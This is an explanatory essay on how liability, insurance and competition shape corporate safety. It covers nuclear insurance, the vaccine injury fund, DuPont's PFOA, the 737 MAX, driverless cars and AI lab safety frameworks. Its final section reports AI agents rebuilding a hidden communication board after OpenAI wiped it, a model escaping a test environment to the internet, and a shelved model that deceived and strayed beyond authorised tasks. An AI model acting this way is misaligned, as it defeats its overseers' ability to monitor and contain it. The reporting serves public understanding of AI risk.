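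The Price-Anderson Act made reactor owners buy $60 million of insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the property damage in the worst case. The cap protected owners from larger claims, much as bankruptcy protects a firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes, so even a company with several billion dollars would no longer lose them to the victims of an accident.

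In 1975 Congress began to shift the government's share of accident costs to the industry. Each reactor owner now has to contribute after a serious accident at any American plant. By 2024 the law required $500 million of insurance for each site and up to about $166 million per reactor from its owner, roughly $16 billion in total. Every owner could therefore lose money if another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect and grade plants, though fear of stricter regulation and public opposition could also explain that decision.

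Critics argued that the liability cap would make companies careless, and a federal judge agreed in the 1970s. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), reasoning that reactors still needed a safety licence and that an owner would suffer heavy losses of its own in an accident. Three Mile Island supports the second point. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion.

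Neither argument shows whether the cap reduced safety. The cap covered all of the country's commercial reactors, so there were no uncapped plants to compare them with. Far fewer reactors might also have been built without the cap, so the law could have raised total risk even if it made no owner less careful.

### A fund for vaccine injuries

The 1986 US vaccine injury law dealt with a different problem. Vaccines protect many people besides the buyer, but the manufacturer collects only a small part of that benefit. Like the fully liable firm in the first example, a manufacturer that pays for every injury may withdraw a vaccine that society is better off having.

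In the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Production problems led to shortages in 1984. Vaccine companies had already withdrawn, whereas the nuclear industry had only told Congress what it would do.

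The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and up to $250,000 for a death. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine.

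Two justices dissented, arguing that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs. The majority thought that regulators, monitoring of side effects and the compensation scheme would provide enough pressure. The tax adds little pressure because it is the same for a safer vaccine and a more dangerous one, just as a state fund for fuel tanks charges the same for safer and riskier tanks.

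The history of the whooping cough vaccine contains evidence for both sides. Manufacturers replaced the old vaccine with one that caused fewer reactions, even though they faced much less liability. But American regulators didn't approve the new vaccine for infants until 1996, about 15 years after Japan began using it. One product is not enough to tell whether more liability would have brought the new vaccine sooner or driven the last manufacturer out of the market.

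### What carries over to AI

A frontier lab has far more to lose than a Texas driller with one old well. For ordinary harms, it resembles the large oil companies, which barely reacted to the bond rule because they could already pay. But even a large company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would put it in the same position as the small drillers.

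Insurance normally makes people less careful because someone else pays for the harm. In Trout's framework, it lowers risk overall only if the insurer's efforts to reduce harm outweigh that effect. An insurer can charge dangerous customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Trout expects the largest gains where the other pressures on a firm are weakest. Customers punish a company whose product injures them, but they may not know or care about a danger to strangers. A firm that cannot pay for a catastrophe, or expects the government to rescue it, has little reason to prevent one.

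Insurers do not always do this. Trout cites cases in which they competed for customers by setting prices too low, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information. For AI, he therefore proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes only. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. A developer could not satisfy the rule by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

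A mutual insurer owned by the labs would copy the most useful feature of the present nuclear scheme, which is that each member loses money if another causes a disaster. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect its members. But a mutual run by a few competitors might prefer lenient standards that suit them all, and one catastrophe could exhaust its funds. The labs would also have to share sensitive information with an insurer partly owned by their rivals.

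Cover can change a firm's decision even when it is smaller than the whole loss. The firm in the first example breaks even at a 10% risk, while society breaks even at about 4.5%. Requiring the firm to post a $24 billion bond would raise its potential loss to $44 billion, against a gain of $2 billion, so it would also break even at about 4.5%. A bond far smaller than the harm is enough because the firm collects only a fifth of the benefit of deployment. However, victims would recover only 12% of their $200 billion loss, and 4.5% is the right limit only if the estimates of gain and harm are correct.

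An insurer that issued this bond would need to know the probability of a catastrophe. At 7% the fair price would be $1.68 billion and the firm would not deploy. If the insurer and the firm both believed the risk was 3%, the price would be $720 million and deployment would look profitable. The insurers in Texas and Michigan could learn from thousands of operators and tanks, but there are no past losses from an AI catastrophe. An insurer would have to rely on safety tests, incident reports and judgement.

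Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI even for smaller claims. In late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital or bank without insurance may use AI more cautiously or ask the developer to accept the liability. A start-up with almost nothing to lose may operate uninsured, which is why the Texas rule was compulsory.

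Liability also does not remove competitive pressure. In Gan's calibrated race model, labs that take into account all the danger from their own systems still gain by arriving early. And if one country required insurance, foreign competitors might not have to pay for it.

The European Union has broadened liability without making insurance compulsory. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to property and lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and liability is not capped. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although a court can presume this in some technically complex cases. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific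 knowledge of the time. This defence is important for AI because its developers do not fully understand it.

The directive also leaves out some of the harms that matter most here. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover losses from a breach. It would probably not cover harm from a model that escaped or was stolen before its developer supplied it to anyone. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to bring negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

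US senators proposed opposite changes to AI developers' liability in the same year. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers pay for more of the harm by letting people sue them for defective products under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would leave more of the cost with professionals who use AI, such as doctors, and with their clients. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail.

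## Company records: DuPont's chemical, Boeing's 737 MAX and driverless cars

Comparisons across thousands of oil wells or factories can show how firms respond to liability, but not what their managers believed about the danger. Lawsuits and official inquiries have made records of those beliefs public for a few companies. The DuPont records cover a harm that took decades to reach the courts, and the Boeing records cover an aircraft that the company developed to keep up with a rival. Driverless cars raise the opposite problem, because delaying a technology that could save lives can also lead to deaths.

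### DuPont's decision in 1984

From 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which hardly break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it.

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew about the chemical PFOA. By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had similar defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities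 or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from the surrounding area, and the samples contained PFOA.

That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to limit the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont carried on as before and later more than doubled production.

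Stopping would have endangered profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, which Shapira and Zingales value at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a present value of $18.8 million. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts, so society would clearly have gained from the incinerator.

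Whether DuPont would have gained depends on what it expected to pay later. Shapira and Zingales assume it foresaw the payments correctly and discount them to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time.

| Payments | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005: class action, health study and monitoring, federal fine | $474 million | $66 million |
| 2017: settlement of 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
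| Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million pays only if the chance of being caught is above 19%. Below that, DuPont's shareholders did better if the company kept polluting.

The long delay accounts for most of this result. If the same payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance of being caught would have been 7.4%. Twenty years sooner, they would have been worth about $650 million and the break-even would have been 2.9%. (The article gives $746 million and 2.5%, which does not fit its own discount rate.)

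The 19% break-even depends on the assumptions. The $18.8 million covers running the incinerator forever. If DuPont had switched it off in 2013, when it stopped using PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even about 15%. Using a long-term interest rate raises the break-even. Ten-year government debt paid 13.5% in May 1984, and at that rate it is about 27%. The break-even would also be higher if the incinerator had prevented only part of the liability, which is likely because the plant had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years. If it had prevented half, the break-even would double from 19% to 38%.

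DuPont and the companies it later split off have agreed to pay much more since 2017. Dhumal and Saha (2025) report a $1.19 billion deal with US water providers in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a settlement with New Jersey under which they will pay $875 million over 25 years and carry out cleanup worth $1.2 billion. Fortune's *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties* (2026) describes a federal settlement with Chemours, which took over the West Virginia plant. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8%, these settlements add about $75 million. Much of that amount concerns other sites and chemicals, but even if the 1984 decision had caused all of it, the break-even would fall only to about 11%.

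### Did the executives expect to get away with it?

Shapira and Zingales cannot establish what odds the executives had in mind. They argue that 19% would have seemed high, because DuPont's eventual punishment depended on four unlikely events:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
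- DuPont's own lawyers wrote frankly about PFOA in emails that they did not expect a court to see.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The victims' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a study of 65,000 people.

If the four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. But this covers only one route to punishment, and there were others. For example, a 3M employee had reported concerns about the chemical to the regulator, and 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical. The chance that somebody would eventually catch DuPont was therefore higher than the chance that this lawyer would.

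The managers may not have calculated at all, and may simply have preferred not to find out how dangerous the chemical was. In 1991, when company scientists asked for money to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". No record shows anyone at the 1984 meeting comparing the cost of the incinerator with the discounted cost of a lawsuit. The memo about the meeting mentions a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard "at low level chronic exposure", although it left out important findings. An internal document did call PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but the article dates this to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another, so it is weak evidence of what executives expected in 1984. The case still shows that carrying on could have been profitable even for a company that foresaw the lawsuits.

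### Why courts, regulators and reputation failed

Victims could not sue over PFOA, a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont worked to keep them from learning about it. A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. When staff circulated a memo on PFOA's effects in 1994, they numbered the copies and collected them for shredding. The largest payment still came about 16 years after the first lawsuit.

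The 1976 law on toxic chemicals presumed that those already in use, including PFOA, were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could demand tests only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence usually had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. The company's own safety guideline for drinking water was 1 part per billion. When tests near the plant found higher levels, a team DuPont had set up with the state regulator raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. A state official who dealt with the case later joined the consulting firm DuPont had hired to carry out its agreement with the state.

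Managers also had little reason to fear for their careers. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the national press took up the story in 2003. Shapira and Zingales found no article that blamed the other ten. This is good evidence that delay protects individuals, but weaker evidence of how reputation affects people who knowingly take a risk, because the board may never have discussed PFOA.

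Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger fines would have helped much. Larger fines would have given DuPont more reason to hide what it knew, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth. They prefer measures that reveal information sooner. Employees who report pollution could receive a share of the penalty, and courts could make companies pay for research into the risks they create. A tax on secret settlements would give victims and companies less reason to keep information from others. Directors could face lawsuits for failing to monitor their company's most serious dangers.

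They want courts to add compound interest to damages to discourage delay. If the interest ran from the time of the harm at the company's discount rate, waiting would no longer make the penalty cheaper. They would also treat chemicals that do not break down as dangerous until the manufacturer shows otherwise, since mistakes with them are hard to reverse. Europe's stricter approach has had limited success so far, partly because regulators still need a lot of evidence to classify a chemical as persistent.

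The law has changed in some of these ways. A 2016 reform requires the EPA to assess old chemicals as well as new ones, and in 2024 the agency limited PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion. According to Fortune, the Trump administration was expected in June 2026 to propose keeping strict limits for two common PFAS but delaying them, and softening the limits for others. The West Virginia plant kept breaking its discharge limits under Chemours for more than five years, until a federal judge ordered it to stop in August 2025. The 2026 settlement includes a $22.5 million civil penalty and lets the company continue making PFAS.

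### How a rival shaped the 737 MAX

Unlike DuPont's managers, Boeing's had a competitor forcing them to decide quickly. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. A month later Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737, a design from the 1960s, and called it the 737 MAX.

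The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), two sensors measured the angle of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the aircraft towards the ground repeatedly. A Boeing engineer had raised this concern during development.

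Competition had its clearest effect on training. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without time in a flight simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required simulator training, which put $150 million at risk on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing later had MCAS removed from the manuals, and most pilots did not know it existed.

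Certification was only a partial check because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

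On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX failed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Three months later Boeing was still asking the FAA to approve the least demanding of five levels of training for MCAS. The FAA provisionally agreed on 1 March 2019. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board.

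Boeing's position was close to that of the follower in a race model, a competitor that knows it is slightly behind and gives up some safety to catch up. The timing supports this, since Boeing chose the faster option within weeks of losing a major customer's exclusive business. But we cannot tell from the files how much safer the aircraft would have been without competition from Airbus. The committee also blames poor management and weak oversight. Its Democratic staff wrote the report and did not compare Boeing with another company. Airbus competed in the same market, and its A320neo had no similar crashes.

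Boeing also differs from the firms in those models because it does not seem to have accepted a known danger. The crashes and the 20-month grounding cost it about $20 billion. Risking that to save $150 million would make sense only if the chance of disaster was below 0.75%. The true threshold was higher, because avoiding simulator training also made the MAX easier to sell to other airlines, but Boeing bore enough of the loss to have a strong reason to be careful. Its main mistake was underestimating the chance of disaster. Competition probably made that mistake more likely, because every question about MCAS threatened the schedule and the promise to Southwest.

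### A regulator's estimate of 15 more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to review the procedure for an aircraft that pushes its own nose down, but the directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). The agency completed a risk analysis on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. The House committee reports that the analysis found the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, with more than 2,900 deaths.

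The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and later justified this by saying it lacked the data to ground them. Its analysis may explain the decision. Koenig (2019), in *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, reports that the 15 crashes would have come over several decades. If spread over 30 years, that is one crash every two years for the full fleet. Fewer than 400 of the roughly 5,000 aircraft ordered were in service, so the implied chance of a crash between the analysis and the Ethiopian disaster was only about 1%.

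That figure depends on an optimistic assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 out of 100 crews to react correctly within ten seconds. Yet two Lion Air crews had already faced the failure on consecutive days, and only one had survived, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit and told them which switches to use. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in a hundred, and crashes rose in proportion, the estimate would be 150.

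The MAX's short history also implied a much higher risk. It had crashed once in its first 17 months of service, and at that rate the chance of another crash within roughly the next three months was about 17%. One crash is very little to base an estimate on, but it was a reason to doubt a calculation that gave 1%. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

### Penalties and the 2020 law

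In January 2021 Boeing admitted that it had misled the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Most of this was compensation for airlines, with $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. In 2024, after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

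Only one person faced criminal charges, a former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted. Shareholders also sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, the kind of lawsuit that Shapira and Zingales want to strengthen. The shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents and a $237.5 million settlement. Insurers paid it, so the directors lost none of their own money.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law makes manufacturers tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that can override a pilot. It gives the agency more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, bans managers from pressuring them, and protects employees who report problems. It also required modern cockpit warnings on aircraft certified after December 2022. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress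 exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

The FAA's internal review found no violation of its rules in the certification of MCAS, so a penalty for breaking existing rules would have done little to prevent the design. The new disclosure rules are more relevant, provided companies recognise which assumptions are dangerous enough to disclose.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

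More testing of the 737 MAX would have delayed a slightly more efficient aircraft, whereas delaying driverless cars can lead to deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the policy institute RAND, explains a model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares two release dates for the cars.

In the early scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of miles driven. In the late scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, and they reach 80% of miles within 30 years. By 2070, early release has saved 1.1 million lives and late release 580,000.

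Driverless cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers would save few lives at first. Human drivers were responsible for most of the roughly 37,000 deaths on US roads in 2016. If these cars replaced a tenth of human driving, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. The large gain comes later, because early release gives developers more driving experience to improve the cars with and gives buyers 20 more years to adopt them.

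Kalra and Groves tested 500 combinations of assumptions. They found that releasing driverless cars early saves more lives in the short term under nearly all of them and in the long term under every one, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. The result could still be wrong, because all 500 combinations were run through the same model. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread, and that users supply those figures. Early sale would have a smaller advantage if developers could learn as much from simulations and small supervised fleets.

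The model also assumes that regulators know how safe the cars are. American drivers have about 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a fatal accident before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was 10% safer would take far longer. So a regulator who tried to follow the early-release policy could easily approve a car that was more dangerous than a human driver.

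RAND notes that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and Kalra suggests a release date between the two scenarios. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work. The model is also limited because it counts road deaths one by one, although cars that share software can all make the same mistake. An attacker who took control of a whole fleet could cause a disaster that the cars' past safety record would not predict.

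### Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Its software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking system during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was watching a show on a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had sold its driverless-car business by then.

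In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, within weeks of a crash in San Francisco. Another car had hit a pedestrian and thrown her in front of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The state acted partly because, it said, Cruise had not shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first. It later paid fines of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 for a false one. The suspension did Cruise far more harm than either fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in the company.

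Cruise was punished within weeks, while DuPont's largest payment took 33 years. Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and the two cases fit that pattern. The feared backlash against the whole industry did not follow. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, kept expanding.

Juries have begun to punish makers of less automated cars as well. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, who had been looking for a dropped phone, but $200 million of the award was punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal. A person must supervise Autopilot, so the verdict does not settle who should pay when a car has no driver.

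Since 2021 federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The government relaxed the rules in 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), a review by Washington, D.C.'s transportation department (DDOT), stresses the need for consistent reporting and for state and federal rules that fit together.

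*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, Waymo's cars have so far had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and no deaths. The reduction in serious crashes is too large for small errors in the comparison to explain, but the absence of deaths is much weaker evidence that the cars are safer. Human drivers would have caused about one fatal accident on average over the roughly 100 million miles the cars had driven, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if the cars were no safer.

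Waymo spent years testing with safety drivers and then expanded city by city. That is closer to Kalra's middle course than to selling cars that are only slightly safer, so Waymo's success does not confirm the RAND model's case for selling such cars. Waymo has also had failures shared across its fleet, which the model leaves out. In late 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after several had illegally passed stopped school buses. A software update can quickly correct such an error across the fleet, but until then every car may repeat it.

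### The cases that never reach court

These files cannot show how often companies take such risks. Suppose 100 firms discover a danger like PFOA. Ninety pay for safety, ten do not, and victims catch two of the ten. The public record then covers only the two firms that were caught, and their files would look the same if only ten of the 100 had paid for safety.

An amnesty in 1991 revealed cases that outsiders usually miss. The EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they should have disclosed earlier. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Many of those risks may have been much smaller than PFOA's, but the response shows how little of what companies knew had reached the regulator before the amnesty.

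The documents within each case are also selected. Victims' lawyers look for the most damaging ones, and a company that trains its staff not to write things down leaves fewer to find. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for long-term planning, so it seemed unlikely to behave this way. DuPont is therefore a strong example of how deterrence can fail, but a poor basis for estimating how many chemical companies would have done the same.

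Selection is less of a problem in aviation, because investigators examine every fatal airline crash whether or not anyone sues, but they rarely publish the internal files of a manufacturer whose aircraft did not crash. Driverless taxis offer the best data of the three. Companies must report their crashes, and researchers can divide those by the miles driven to get a rate that includes uneventful trips. There is no similar count of chemical companies that found a danger and bought equipment, such as an incinerator, to control it.

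## What AI companies have done when speed and safety conflicted, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so the framework isn't binding as a law would be, but it shows how the company plans to respond to a less careful rival.

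### What the frameworks allow when a rival takes less care

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, states that some precautions benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers take them, so the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

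Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar exception in 2024. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The new version of the policy separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry.

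Like the break-even rule for a firm whose rival may deploy anyway, these exceptions make sense mainly if the two companies' systems have the same dangers. OpenAI's condition about overall risk covers cases where the dangers differ. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met, probably while losing customers to the rival.

### OpenAI slows down after its own accident

A framework works only if the company knows roughly what its models can do, and the Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI did not know this. According to a UN panel's account, summarised in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the incident began in May 2026, when OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic. They did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board that its agents were using to communicate, but the agents built a new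 one within days of the tests restarting.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a slower pace of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

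*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting its safety framework. It also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

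The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, so the same computers can do about five-sixths as much work. If a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, as Gan assumes, a year's progress would take about 13 months. The real delay would be shorter, because OpenAI does not monitor all its research this way. OpenAI has just had a serious breach, so it might accept this small delay even if it cared only about its own losses.

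OpenAI held Astra back only briefly. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released it two days later. That weekend, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two days after he wrote this, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

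That same week, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training frees computers for paying customers, so a pause during a shortage costs a company less and is weaker evidence that it is putting safety first.

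OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September, after one escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

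OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is stronger evidence than a call for caution, because the company gave up sales of a product it had already paid to develop. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. The lost revenue is hard to measure, though, and customers waited only weeks longer for a new model, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. An agent that deceives its users is also a bad product, so a company that ignored the harm to everyone else might have shelved it too.

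### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

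Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues, so the run may start in January with better methods than it would have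 had in November.

The two figures imply very different losses in Gan's calibrated race, where arriving a month late lowers a lab's one-in-three chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Arriving six weeks late would lower Anthropic's chance by about 2.3 points, while arriving two or three days late would lower it by about 0.14 points.

Even the larger sacrifice might be in Anthropic's own interest. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and a competitor that stole them would get the results of its research without paying for them. Better security also protects the public from criminals who might use a stolen model, but Anthropic could want better security without caring about the public. The pause in releases is somewhat better evidence of concern for others, because misuse often harms people who are not customers. But misuse could also lead to lawsuits against Anthropic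 and damage its reputation.

The 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which may be stricter than the law Amodei has in mind.

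A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the training delay was real, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement, but an evaluator inside the company could compare the original training schedule with the new one. Another commenter noted that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic risked falling less far behind.

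### Attempts at a common rule

Amodei had first called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face breach. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults but greater ability might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

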